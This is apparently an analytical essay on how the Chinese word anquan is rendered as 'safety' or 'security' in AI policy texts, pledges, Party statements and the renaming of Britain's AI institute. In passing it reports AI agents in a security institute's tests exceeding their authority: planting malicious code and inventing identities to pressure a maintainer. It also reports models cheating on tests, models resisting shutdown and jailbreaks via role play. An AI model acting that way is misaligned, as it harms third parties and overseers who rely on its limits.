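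Colville added that two scientists who worked on the standard had also written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Matt Sheehan, a colleague at Carnegie. He offered this as further evidence of how China understands the pledge, but it could equally support Singer, because some people who write content rules also work on the risks that worry Western researchers. Wang Yingchun is probably another example. One of the standard's main drafters has that name, as does the researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory who linked version 2.0 of the Framework to humanity's survival.

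### The chatbot test

For readers who still doubted him, Colville asked three Chinese models (Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek's R1-0528) in English whether they could recommend any exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The sample questions list Uyghur cultural preservation under "undermining national unity".

The Zhipu and DeepSeek models produced no recommendations, only stock statements about the government's work to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Qwen3's output included some programmes, but also praised the government and steered towards official initiatives. In response to a test question about democratisation in Taiwan, Zhipu's model generated the reply that there was no such thing.

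This is good evidence that political limits affect the answers of models from companies that signed the pledge, even when the user writes in English. Colville used DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, an outside provider, so the limits are probably in the model and not just in a filter on DeepSeek's own app. But the test was very small, with one main question and no Western model for comparison. It also couldn't have settled the argument with Singer, because you can't tell from answers about Uyghur culture whether a company also checks that its model won't help someone make a pathogen.

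A product from Huawei, another signatory, supports Colville more directly. In September 2025 Huawei presented DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a retrained version of DeepSeek's open model. According to Business Today (2025), Huawei built it to avoid politically sensitive discussion, toxic speech and encouragement of illegal activity. Huawei reported that the model blocked political content almost every time in routine use, but only about 40 percent of the time when users tried role play or coded prompts. These figures cover both forbidden remarks that arise by accident and those that users deliberately provoke. Huawei therefore put "Safe" in the model's English name and counted political control as part of that safety.

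### What each argument can prove

Singer's comparison shows that CAICT knew the Seoul text and wanted Chinese companies to make similar promises. It can't show how much the companies care about each promise, because all seventeen signed the same text, and a company can sign a sentence about frontier research to please a ministry or reassure foreign customers.

Colville shows that the same companies work under a standard in which anquan includes political control. Foreigners should therefore know that when a Chinese company uses the term "AI safety", it may well include censorship. But this doesn't establish that political security comes first in this pledge. The pledge contains no mention of it, and two of the six commitments are about poisoned data and vulnerable servers.

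Red-teaming illustrates the difficulty, because Singer used it to link the pledge to Seoul and Colville used it to link the pledge to the standard's question bank. CAICT's 2026 report describes red-teaming as an expert team attacking a model as an attacker would, to make it leak information, evade ethical rules or cross red lines. That is close to Western usage and quite unlike working through a bank of prepared questions. But the AIIA's own safety benchmark, which CAICT also runs, began with content safety, data security and ethics, and its 2025 revision has five headings, with content first and "frontier" last. The pledge's organisers evidently count both kinds of work as anquan.

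The two readings are compatible, and Zhipu fits both. Its chatbot denied that Taiwan had democratised, but the company was also the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) covers eight leading developers, and Zhipu is the only one whose corporate leadership signed. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud did.

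### What Carnegie and the signatories did next

Carnegie had already conceded much of Colville's point. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (June 2025), Singer, Elmgren and Guest described "content security" as the immediate priority of Chinese AI policy in 2021 and 2022, and the anquan assessments in the 2023 generative AI rules as aimed mainly at politically sensitive output. They also noted that Chinese evaluators test for harm to the national image as well as for advice on making dangerous chemicals. They argued that concern about catastrophe had joined the older concern about content without replacing it.

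The closest thing to a reply came in October from Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), though *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* does not mention Colville. They still think the pledge closely mirrors the Seoul commitments, but they put more weight on whether companies keep their promises. They found that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy everywhere and that none of the three Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. Two of the three, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined in February (MLex, 2025). Checking compliance is a much more useful test than comparing wording. Sheehan and Singer's reading of Framework 2.0, from the same month as the October paper, also put information control first.

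Elmgren and colleagues also pointed out that DeepSeek was missing from the "second round" of commitments, meaning the expanded version of July 2025. A reader objected below the article that there had been no second round to sign, only a plan for further work, and that DeepSeek had just reported on how it was carrying out the original pledge. The reader seems to be right about the signatures. According to CAICT's announcement, as reprinted by Secrss, CAICT released the text with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai laboratory and other institutes. The announcement lists no companies as signatories, so DeepSeek's absence is poor evidence that it had lost interest. However, the text is presented as a code of conduct, which is more than a "plan".

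CAICT and Elmgren and colleagues agree that the 2025 version has more on frontier risk. Its sixth commitment covers attacks better, adding a promise to guard against the abuse of AI in high-risk settings. But it drops the 2024 wording on bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements", and the last of these was the only phrase about AI that people can't control.

CAICT reports that 18 signatories disclosed 43 examples of good practice in July 2025, covering their safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans. This is more than most voluntary pledges produce, but the companies chose the examples themselves, and CAICT's report recommends testing to confirm that such disclosures are true.

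In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), no Chinese company made the top three, but Zhipu, under its newer name Z.ai, had disclosed more about how it assesses risk. The index's reviewers still found disclosures lacking across the industry, with important risks under-addressed and external reviews that were not truly independent. They also praised Chinese companies for safety practices that Chinese regulation requires, such as labelling AI content and reporting incidents.

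Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September 2026. Developers sometimes stage a release to find problems before everyone has the model, but they can also have commercial reasons. The most substantial Chinese work on frontier risk in 2025 came from the Shanghai laboratory, which had not signed the pledge. With Concordia AI, it published a framework for managing such risks and tested Chinese and foreign models against it. Elmgren and colleagues called this a significant step but judged the Chinese field far less mature than the American and British ones.

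### An association with two names

The body that launched the expanded pledge is called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in English. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development, replaces "network" with "association" and leaves out "research".

Singer and colleagues suggest the order may be deliberate, to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. They think "association" may have been meant to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The name wasn't quite settled at the time of the launch, when Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who became its main public advocate, called it a "Network" in an English newspaper article.

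The Chinese name may put development first simply because official Chinese normally puts it before anquan, as in the Framework's "equal emphasis on development and security". That convention doesn't explain why the English name puts safety first. When the scientist Zeng Yi spoke at the United Nations in September 2024, one of his slides gave the name as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", with development first even for a foreign audience. Somebody changed the order in the five months before the launch in Paris in February 2025.

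The document that the Association shared in Paris supports Singer and colleagues' reading. In its Chinese opening, countries are keen to cooperate on "AI development and safety governance" (人工智能发展和安全治理), while the English omits "development" and has "AI safety and governance". Where the Chinese calls for early warning (预警) of AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, the English is firmer and calls for "early warning thresholds". A threshold is a specific commitment and much closer to Seoul's red lines. Elmgren and colleagues quote the English phrase and write that the document "establishes" such thresholds. This is one of the few cases in which readers demonstrably took more from the English than the Chinese supports, though they did so because of the word "thresholds", not "safety".

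Most readers saw the Association as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that the Association's founders framed it that way, and Fu said so explicitly. The comparison is fair for its diplomatic role. But the British institute tests models, while in 2025 the Association had no staff or budget of its own and did no testing, though some of its members did. Its website was only in English, and since its main job was to represent China abroad, its English name arguably mattered more than its Chinese one.

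## Statements by Party leaders and the state security minister, 2024 to 2026

When Party leaders mention AI, they often do so in a single clause of a long text, so a translator choosing between "safety" and "security" has little to go on except the neighbouring sentences. Readers of the company pledge had six commitments to compare.

### Twelve characters in a reform plan

The Party's Central Committee adopted a decision on reform at its Third Plenum in July 2024. ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* describes it as a 50-page document with 300 measures to be achieved by 2029. One measure is 建立人工智能安全监管制度, literally "establish an AI anquan supervision system".

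The Party's translators, at the Institute of Party History and Literature (中央党史和文献研究院), produced the official English version. In it, the Party promises to improve cybersecurity and to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

The official English is more definite than the Chinese, which is a verb followed by a string of nouns. The Chinese leaves open whether the supervisors are meant to stop AI from doing harm, protect it from attack, or both. The English adds a purpose and makes AI the thing that has to be safe. Other writers then shortened the English. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #20* puts "instituting oversight systems to ensure AI safety" in quotation marks. This replaces an ordinary description, "the safety of artificial intelligence," with a phrase that is also the name of a research field. The field's name isn't in the Chinese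 either.

The clause ends item 51 of the decision, which is in the part on national security (part 13). Anquan occurs seven times in that item, counting the heading.

| Chinese | Official English | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 公共安全 | public security | heading of the item |
| 大安全大应急框架 | overall safety and emergency response framework | disasters and other emergencies |
| 安全生产 | workplace safety | accidents at work |
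| 食品药品安全 | food and drug safety | harmful food and medicines |
| 生物安全 | biosafety and biosecurity | laboratory accidents, and deliberate release |
| 网络安全 | cybersecurity | networks and their data |
| 人工智能安全 | the safety of artificial intelligence | open |

Most of the item is about accidents and disasters, so "public safety" would have been better in the heading than "public security", which makes many English readers think of the police. The other items in part 13 deal with the national security system, social order, and security in foreign affairs. If the drafters had seen AI mainly as a danger to the Party or a weapon of foreign powers, they could have put it in one of those items.

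Item 40 of the decision, one of the items on culture, promises better mechanisms for "developing and managing generative artificial intelligence", alongside the management of online content and public opinion. Because the decision already covers political control of what AI produces there, such control is less likely to be the main point of item 51. It could still be the main point, because the clause in item 51 shares a sentence with cybersecurity, and Chinese cybersecurity law includes duties to delete forbidden content.

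"Safety" is a defensible translation here, and better than "security" if a translator may use only one word. But the translators could have written "safety and security" for AI, just as they wrote "biosafety and biosecurity" for 生物安全 in the previous sentence.

### Was Xi worried about catastrophe?

Several English-language readers took the clause as a sign that Chinese leaders were starting to worry about AI as some Western researchers do. ChinaTalk's subtitle listed "AI Safety" as one of the plenum's four main technology topics. China Media Project (2024) wrote that the decision showed AI safety moving rapidly up the Party's agenda, and its next sentence was about Politburo members and scientists who had acknowledged that AI could be disastrous for humanity. They did give these warnings, but on other occasions, and the decision itself contains nothing about what could go wrong with AI.

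In August 2024 The Economist asked in a headline whether Xi Jinping was an "AI doomer", citing a study guide for Party officials as evidence. It quoted the guide's call for China to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety", and also reported a passage on keeping AI controllable because the fate of mankind depends on it.

The line about growth is weak evidence. "Safety" there is almost certainly a translation of anquan, and Xi has for years told officials to balance development with anquan in speeches about the whole economy. If the word were translated as "security", the line would sound like routine Party doctrine. The passage on the fate of mankind is stronger evidence. It suggests that at least some of the people who wrote the Party's explanations had very large dangers in mind, though guides of this kind also include much solemn language that carries no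 commitment.

Chinese scholars who wrote about the same clause didn't necessarily read it this way. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, treat it as a matter of governance and economic policy. They are industrial economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and the journal ran their article under a heading on studying the plenum. Their abstract describes supervision of AI anquan as both a necessary response to risk and a first step toward releasing new sources of growth. The English title uses "Security" where the Party's translators use "safety" for the same Chinese phrase. An English reader of both would probably think the economists were discussing something other than what the Party had promised.

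Official study material also shows how small the clause was. Beijing Institute of Technology (2024) assigned the decision as August reading in its professional ethics course for teachers, alongside the plenum's communiqué, Xi's explanation of the decision and two interviews with the education minister. Staff were presumably reading for the parts on education. Publishers under the Party's Propaganda and Organization Departments issued an official question-and-answer guide, which CSIS excerpted in English as *100 Questions for Study and Guidance*. CSIS chose excerpts on subjects such as industrial upgrading, supply chains, military reform and demographic change.

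The guide's answer on supply chains explains what anquan means in another part of the decision. A supply chain has resilience and anquan if it can recover from external shocks, keep working under "blockades and suppression", and perform its basic functions in extreme situations. Anquan clearly does not mean product safety here. The clause on AI is harder to translate because the drafters included no such explanation.

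### Monitoring, early warning and emergency response

Xi spoke about AI at greater length on 25 April 2025, when the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, held its first study session on the subject since 2018. In CSET's translation of the official readout, Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". To ensure AI's "safety, reliability, and controllability", officials were to write laws and ethical rules and "construct systems for technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response".

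Concordia AI called this one of the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document until then, and contrasted it with the vaguer plenum clause. An analysis in ChinaTalk made the same comparison and added that the wording resembled the documents China's new counterpart to the AI safety institutes had circulated in Paris two months earlier. The Paris text called for early warning of catastrophic risks.

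The mention of emergency response narrows the meaning. Such measures are for sudden events, so the sentence is unlikely to be mainly about biased hiring software or gradual job losses. Emergency response also fits a dangerous malfunction better than the routine filtering of a chatbot's answers.

But the vocabulary is less distinctive than it looks in English. In the 2024 decision the Party also promised monitoring and early warning for infectious diseases, biosafety and biosecurity, and national security as a whole. Chinese officials apply the same routine to almost any serious risk. Its use for AI shows that the leadership considered AI a serious risk, but not whether they were thinking of a runaway model, a cyberattack or a wave of fabricated rumours, since a government can monitor and give warning of all three.

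"Controllability" (可控) commonly means either human control over a technology or independence from foreign suppliers. The guide to the plenum decision uses it in the second sense, describing industries with a phrase translated as "independent controllability, security, and reliability". In the Politburo readout, nearly the same Chinese words are translated as "safety, reliability, and controllability". Both translations are probably right. Xi did speak about self-reliance in chips and software at the same Politburo session, but the sentence on controllability comes straight after the one on risks, so it more naturally refers to control over the technology's behaviour.

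"Safety" is the better word for the sentence on risks, but other features of the session count against concluding that the Politburo spent it on catastrophe. Concordia AI noted that the readout does not mention generative AI or artificial general intelligence, and that the guest lecturer, Zheng Nanning, is an expert in computer vision who has rarely discussed large models in public. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the session saw its main message as the adoption of AI throughout the economy, rather than a race towards general intelligence.

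Xi was much clearer in July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to Xinhua, Xi repeated the formula about monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and added a call to guard against abuse and malicious use (防范滥用恶用). Xi also told the conference that AI must always remain under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). These additions explicitly cover attacks and accidents. The second also removes the doubt about what "controllable" means, because "under human control" would not describe a reduced dependence on imported chips.

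In the same speech, Xi objected to countries that stretch the concept of national security (国家安全) in AI and put their own security above that of others. He used the word anquan both for a quality he wanted more of in AI and for an excuse he wanted countries to use less. A translator has to write something like "safe and controllable" for the first and "national security" for the second. Both passages keep their meaning in English, but readers can no longer see that Xi used the same word in each.

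### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. On 13 September 2026, *China Cyberspace*, the internet regulator's magazine, published a long article by Chen on AI. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translates the start of the article's title as "Comprehensively Build a Strong Security Barrier for Artificial Intelligence".

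JRJ, a Chinese financial site, reprinted the passage on risks. The table lists Chen's headings in their original order, with a fairly literal translation. It also classifies them by attacks, accidents and political control, which Chen did not do.

| Chen's heading | English | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 系统性影响政治安全环境 | systemic effects on the political security environment | political control, and attacks |
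| 颠覆性升级网络攻防态势 | a disruptive upgrade of cyber offence and defence | attacks |
| 规模性放大窃密泄密风险 | large-scale growth in the theft and leaking of secrets | attacks, partly accidents |
| 垄断性加剧科技发展失衡 | monopolies that worsen imbalances in technology | none of the three |
| 结构性冲击社会治理体系 | structural shocks to social governance | mostly accidents |
| 根本性变革军事斗争形态 | fundamental change in the forms of military struggle | attacks |

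Chen said the threat to politics comes from "hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives, who use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk and wage a war of public opinion against China. This is an attack, but its target is the political system, and Chen counted the spread of "harmful information" as part of it. Chen's paragraph does not mention a chatbot that criticises the Party without any prompting from abroad. Its version of political security is therefore narrower than the one in the generative AI service standard, which covers such content regardless of who or what produced it.

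On hacking, Chen cited two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI had made it much faster to find software flaws and write malware. The paragraph on secrets is mainly about foreign spies, but it also covers Chinese users who carelessly enter sensitive information into foreign AI products. In that paragraph, Chen also mentioned a popular open-source agent known as "lobster" (龙虾), because outsiders could hijack the control it has over a user's device.

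The complaint about monopolies covers export controls, closed models and technical standards. It resembles the supply-chain risk in TC260's Framework, and it fits "attack" only if a trade restriction counts as one. Chen came closest to what engineers call safety in the paragraph on social governance, which covers opaque algorithms that amplify prejudice, automated decisions that nobody can be held responsible for, and laws that lag behind the technology, although it also mentions poisoned data.

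Chen hardly used the word anquan for any of this, and where it does appear, it nearly always refers to the state. It occurs six times in the six paragraphs. Four of these are in the paragraph on politics, in references to political, institutional and ideological anquan. The other two are in a remark about users who lack anquan awareness and a phrase about countries that restrict technology in the name of national anquan. The word does not appear in the paragraphs on hacking, social governance and war.

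"Security" is the right translation for the article as a whole, though "safety" would suit a few sentences. Cowhig translates anquan as "safe" where Chen repeats Xi's wish for AI that is "beneficial, safe, and equitable", and as "security" nearly everywhere else.

The six risks are propaganda, hackers, spies, trade barriers, weak regulation and war. They do not include AI that escapes human control. In an earlier article, published in the Party journal *Qiushi* in April 2025, Chen wrote only a paragraph on AI and asked for technologies that are, in Concordia AI's translation, "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". Concordia AI took the slogan to suggest concern about loss of control. That reading was possible, but because Chen's later, fuller account of the ministry's worries leaves out loss of control, the slogan now looks like poor evidence of Chen's views on it.

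A national security official could have included it. Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, argued in a Party-run journal in February 2025 that China should put existential risks from AI on its national security agenda. TC260 released version 3.0 of its Framework, which gives examples of models resisting shutdown, a day after Chen's article appeared. Officials in the same system were evidently using the word anquan while working on different dangers.

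### How the English-language press presented Chen's article

The article got wide coverage, and nearly everyone translated anquan as "security". They differed much more over which of the six risks to put first.

Two news reports opened with political stability. Rao's Semafor report, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026), began with threats to China's "political, economic, and social stability". A Bloomberg report, which Business Standard published as *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), mentioned both political stability and critical infrastructure in its first sentence.

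Technology and cybersecurity reporters led with the American models instead, as in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, The Next Web, 2026) and *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, The Record, 2026). Both reporters also noted that Chen had listed six risks, with politics first, and had given no example of an attack with either model. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) opened with Chen's proposed remedy, then covered the risks in the order Chen listed them.

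| Account | What comes first | English for anquan |
|---|---|---|
| Rao | political, economic and social stability | security |
| Business Standard | political stability and infrastructure | security, and "safety" once |
| Stan | American models | security |
| Martin | American models | security |
| The Straits Times | American models | security |
| China Daily | a system to control risks | security |
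| Cowhig | ideological and national security | mostly security |

The Reuters report in The Straits Times is the one most likely to mislead, although its single sentence on the article is accurate. The sentence mentions only the American models and Chen's call to strengthen "AI security", which is a correct translation. But it opens the first section of a report headlined "How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control". Because of the headline and the choice of details, a reader could easily conclude that the state security minister had joined the warnings about runaway AI.

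Bloomberg's report uses the word "safety" once, when it compares Chen with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had just called for slower development. It says that Chen "also emphasised safety", but heavily qualifies this in the same sentence, because Chen saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry. English has no single word that covers both men's concerns. The Chinese word anquan would have covered both without qualification, but it would have hidden the difference that the reporter wanted to explain.

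Semafor's headline pairs the warnings with Beijing's rejection of American calls to slow down, so someone who saw only the headline might attribute the rejection to Chen. According to Bloomberg, Chen's article doesn't mention those calls. The state newspaper Global Times had been more direct, calling Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War" tactic, according to a report carried by The Straits Times.

Translators also had trouble with 制度安全, one of the three things that Chen said hostile forces threaten. Chen meant the political system, but Bloomberg, The Record and China Daily all use "institutional security", which could make an English reader think of courts or universities. Semafor's summary uses "the security of the country's political regime", which is closer, though "regime" has a hostile tone that the Chinese lacks. "The security of the political system" would avoid both problems.

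China Daily's account is the only one of these written for the Chinese state, and it is milder than the original. It covers all six risks but leaves out the names of the two American models, the phrase about a war of public opinion, and Chen's example of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. The newspaper may have wanted to avoid irritating Washington before the bilateral talks planned for later that month, or it may just have been short of space.

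China Daily reported that Chen proposed an "AI security supervision platform" to monitor risks and provide early warnings. The Chinese is very probably 人工智能安全监管, the same eight characters that the Party's translators translated in the 2024 plenum decision as oversight to ensure "the safety of artificial intelligence". Monitoring and early warning are also part of Xi's formula from the Politburo session, which foreign analysts had read as a fairly specific statement on AI safety. In the state security minister's article, which lists political security first, the same terms describe something closer to counter-intelligence. Both translations are defensible in context. But if an official said that a new platform carries out the plenum decision, the different translations would leave English readers puzzled by a connection that is obvious in Chinese.

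### The rules planned in November 2026

In early November 2026 an official at China's economic planning agency, named only as Wang in English summaries, described plans for a broad set of AI rules. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated digest that draws partly on Bloomberg, summarizes the plans. The government would legislate on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. It would also issue ethical guidance, and safety standards for AI systems from development to deployment. Officials would monitor AI's effect on jobs, protect workers who lose theirs, and revise outdated rules.

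The English digest stresses accidents and mentions neither hackers nor political content. According to the digest, the planned protections have been called among the most comprehensive efforts against AI that escapes human control. The rules would probably cover companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Wang said that AI safety was too large a problem for any one company, industry or country, and asked for international cooperation.

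This is secondhand evidence of a plan, with no text or date for any of the rules. The plan fits what other officials had been doing. The Straits Times reported that a senior foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. In May, the internet regulator and other bodies had issued guidelines on AI agents. The "security risks" in them, in Reuters' English wording, include poisoned data, manipulated algorithms, vulnerable systems and "operational loss of control". The guidelines also leave the final decision over an agent's autonomous actions to its user.

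"Safety" is therefore a reasonable word for the plans as Wang presented them, at least until a Chinese draft is available to check it against. Foreign readers are most likely to be surprised by the scope of "safety standards", because the standard for generative AI services is also an anquan standard, and its list of risks begins with inciting subversion of state power.

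## Putting "safety" and "security" into Chinese

Translators working into Chinese have the opposite problem, because the usual Chinese word for both "safety" and "security" is anquan. This matters little in a text that uses only one of the two English words. When a text depends on the difference, the translator has to find another Chinese word, explain the English terms or leave the distinction out.

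### Britain renames an institute

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

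Much of the English-language commentary took this as a change of direction. Meyer (2025) used the headline *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* had a section headed "AI Safety Is Dead, Long Live AI Security" and said the institute would now work on countering AI cyber threats, which is much narrower than the list in the press release. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute saw the government turning towards using advanced AI in defence and national security.

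The government's account was less dramatic. Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name "better reflects" the institute's focus, which implies that the institute already had that focus. Even Meyer's article describes the old institute's purpose as tackling "security risks", including humanity losing control of a superintelligent AI.

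By "security" in the new name, Kyle meant protection against intentional harm, with national security in mind, rather than the word's strict engineering meaning. The name therefore signalled that the institute would concentrate on people who use AI to do harm and leave bias to others, but not that it had given up on accidents. In a written statement to Parliament ten days later (copy at Parallel Parliament, 2025), Kyle passed on a warning that risks may also come "from the models themselves". In October 2026 the AI Security Institute still said on its homepage that governments should help make advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial".

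### The same institute in Chinese

"Safety" and "security" are both usually translated into Chinese as *anquan*, so when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the usual Chinese translation of the name stayed the same.

Zhang, Wu and Hu (2026) work around this in *英国人工智能发展现状与治理模式*, a Shanghai study of British AI for Chinese companies expanding abroad. They give the old name as AI 安全研究所 and the new one as AI 安全研究院, each with the English beside it. Both names keep anquan (安全), and only the word for "institute" changes, from 研究所 to 研究院. 研究院 usually suggests a larger or grander body, so a reader who ignored the English might think Britain had upgraded the institute.

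Their explanation is better than the name. They write that the institute's duties grew from assessing models to managing AI risks with a broader national security dimension, which is roughly what the British government wanted to convey. But they use the old name for the institute's work later in 2025 and the new one for a statutory regulator that they expect a future law to create, so a reader could easily think Britain has two institutes instead of one.

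Chinese news reports from the summer and autumn of 2026 simply use 英国人工智能安全研究所, a translation that fits either English name.

- Qiezi (2026), in *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊*, has a shorter form with "AI" in Latin letters. The article covers tests in which all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat.
- Lü (2026), in *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控*, uses the full name, with the abbreviation AISI, for a report on agents that acted without permission.
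- Zhang Jiawei (2026), in *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为*, uses it for the same report in a dispatch for Xinhua, the state news agency.
- Eastmoney's *英国机构呼吁加强前沿AI安全管理* (2026), a reposted Xinhua item from October, uses it too.

The opening sentence of the October item uses anquan five times, once in the institute's name and then to describe risks, assessment methods, technical practices and the conduct of AI development. An English translator would have to write "Security" in the name, because the institute chose that word, but would probably write "safety" for most of the others. To English readers, it would then look as if a security body had taken on safety work outside its remit.

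The unchanged Chinese name fits the work described in the report that Lü and Zhang Jiawei covered. The institute ran 122 tests of AI agents on a hacking exercise, with internet access switched on and some of the developers' safeguards switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions that were clearly outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a real maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. As in the examples of AI-run cyberattacks in TC260's Framework 3.0, what was an accident for the testers was also an attack on someone else. According to Lü, the institute concluded that agents that exceed their authority can cause harm, as can people who misuse models.

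Chinese readers therefore missed the name change, but the Chinese name still gave them a fair idea of what the institute does.

### "Safe, secure and trustworthy" at the United Nations

Leaving a name alone does not help when "safe" and "secure" appear side by side. On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), whose full English title ends with "for sustainable development". Mishra (2024), in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, reports that the United States led the drafting and that more than 120 other countries backed the text.

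The official Chinese text is titled 抓住安全、可靠和值得信赖的人工智能系统带来的机遇，促进可持续发展. Its three adjectives literally mean "safe, reliable and trustworthy", with 可靠 ("reliable") used where the English has "secure".

Reliability is a different idea. A front door lock that turns smoothly every day for twenty years is reliable, even if a burglar could open it in ten seconds. Zhao, the Wuhan University computer scientist who wants Chinese engineers to separate the two senses of anquan, cites a standard classification that treats reliability as related to safety and security but distinct from both.

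Less is lost than the word-for-word comparison suggests, because 安全 already covers "secure". A Chinese reader may well take the first adjective to mean "safe and secure" and the other two together to mean "trustworthy". That reader still gets the idea of protection, but can't tell that the English had a separate word for it.

The translators probably chose 可靠 because it often follows anquan in Chinese official phrases, including Xi Jinping's call for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. Zhang, Wu and Hu made the same choice when they translated the first principle in Britain's 2023 white paper on AI regulation, "safety, security and robustness", as 安全性、可靠性和稳健性 ("safety, reliability and robustness").

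Russian has much the same difficulty, since безопасность means both safety and security. The Russian text of the resolution uses безопасных, защищенных и надежных, roughly "safe, protected and reliable". The translators kept the idea of protection by adding a different word, защищенных, so a translator can express that idea even in a language with one main word for safety and security.

### Where Chinese has a second word

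Chinese has a separate word for "security", anbao (安保), in some fields, mainly where international organisations need to distinguish it from safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Chinese publications use 核安全 for nuclear safety and 核安保 for nuclear security. The International Civil Aviation Organization has a Global Aviation Safety Plan, 全球航空安全计划, and a Global Aviation Security Plan, 全球航空安保计划. In both pairs, anquan covers accidents, such as a reactor leak or an engine failure, and anbao covers theft, sabotage and hijacking.

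The Chinese government's usage is less consistent. It called the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 核安全峰会, and its 2025 white paper on national security uses 核安全 for nuclear safety and security together. A translator who sees 核安保 can write "nuclear security" with confidence, but 核安全 in a government document may mean safety, security or both.

Anbao (安保) is also common in diplomacy and policing. Zhao cites a joint committee that the Chinese embassy in Peru set up with the Peruvian police and an association of Chinese companies to protect people and premises. The committee's name includes 安保, which readers would understand to mean security, not the prevention of workplace accidents.

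### What Zhao proposes

In May 2026, Zhao proposed bringing this second word, anbao, into computing. Engineers and researchers would keep using anquan for safety, or anquanxing (安全性) for safety as a property. They would use anbao for security as a field or practice, and anbaoxing (安保性) for security as a property of a system.

Zhao gives the new name to security rather than safety because security has a less established general term in Chinese. Chinese engineering standards already use anquan in "functional safety" and similar phrases. Information security and cybersecurity have established names too, but Chinese has no separate general word for security that would also cover, say, a guarded server room or the protection of a model's weights. Zhao also considered anfang, the trade word for alarms and cameras, but rejected it as too closely tied to physical protection.

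The gain is clearest in phrases that contain both ideas.

| English | Anquan for both | Zhao's Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 人工智能安全 | 人工智能安全 |
| AI security | 人工智能安全 | 人工智能安保 |
| safety-security co-assurance | 安全-安全协同保证 | 安全-安保协同保障 |
| security-informed safety | 安全知悉的安全 | 安保知情安全 |

Co-assurance means showing in a coordinated way that a system is both safe and secure. Because Chinese uses anquan for both "safety" and "security", the term comes out as "anquan-anquan co-assurance", which loses the distinction between the two.

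Laws, national standards and institutions would keep their titles. Someone citing the Cybersecurity Law would still write 网络安全, and could add in brackets that the article calls the subject 网络安保. Zhao calls this a dual-track practice and sets out seven rules for it.

1. Give the English word in brackets when "safety" or "security" first comes up.
2. Leave official titles as they are.
3. Don't use anquan alone for security in a title, abstract or list of keywords.
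4. Name both properties when discussing both.
5. Tolerate established usage in writing for the public.
6. Cite Zhao's article instead of arguing the translation again.
7. Collect examples in glossaries, dataset labels, course outlines and peer reviews.

The sixth rule is convenient for Zhao, but it would also save other authors a long footnote.

Zhao's text shows that the proposed translation is still far from standard usage. It opens with the renaming of the British institute but leaves both names in English within a Chinese sentence. Under the proposal, the new name would presumably be 人工智能安保研究所.

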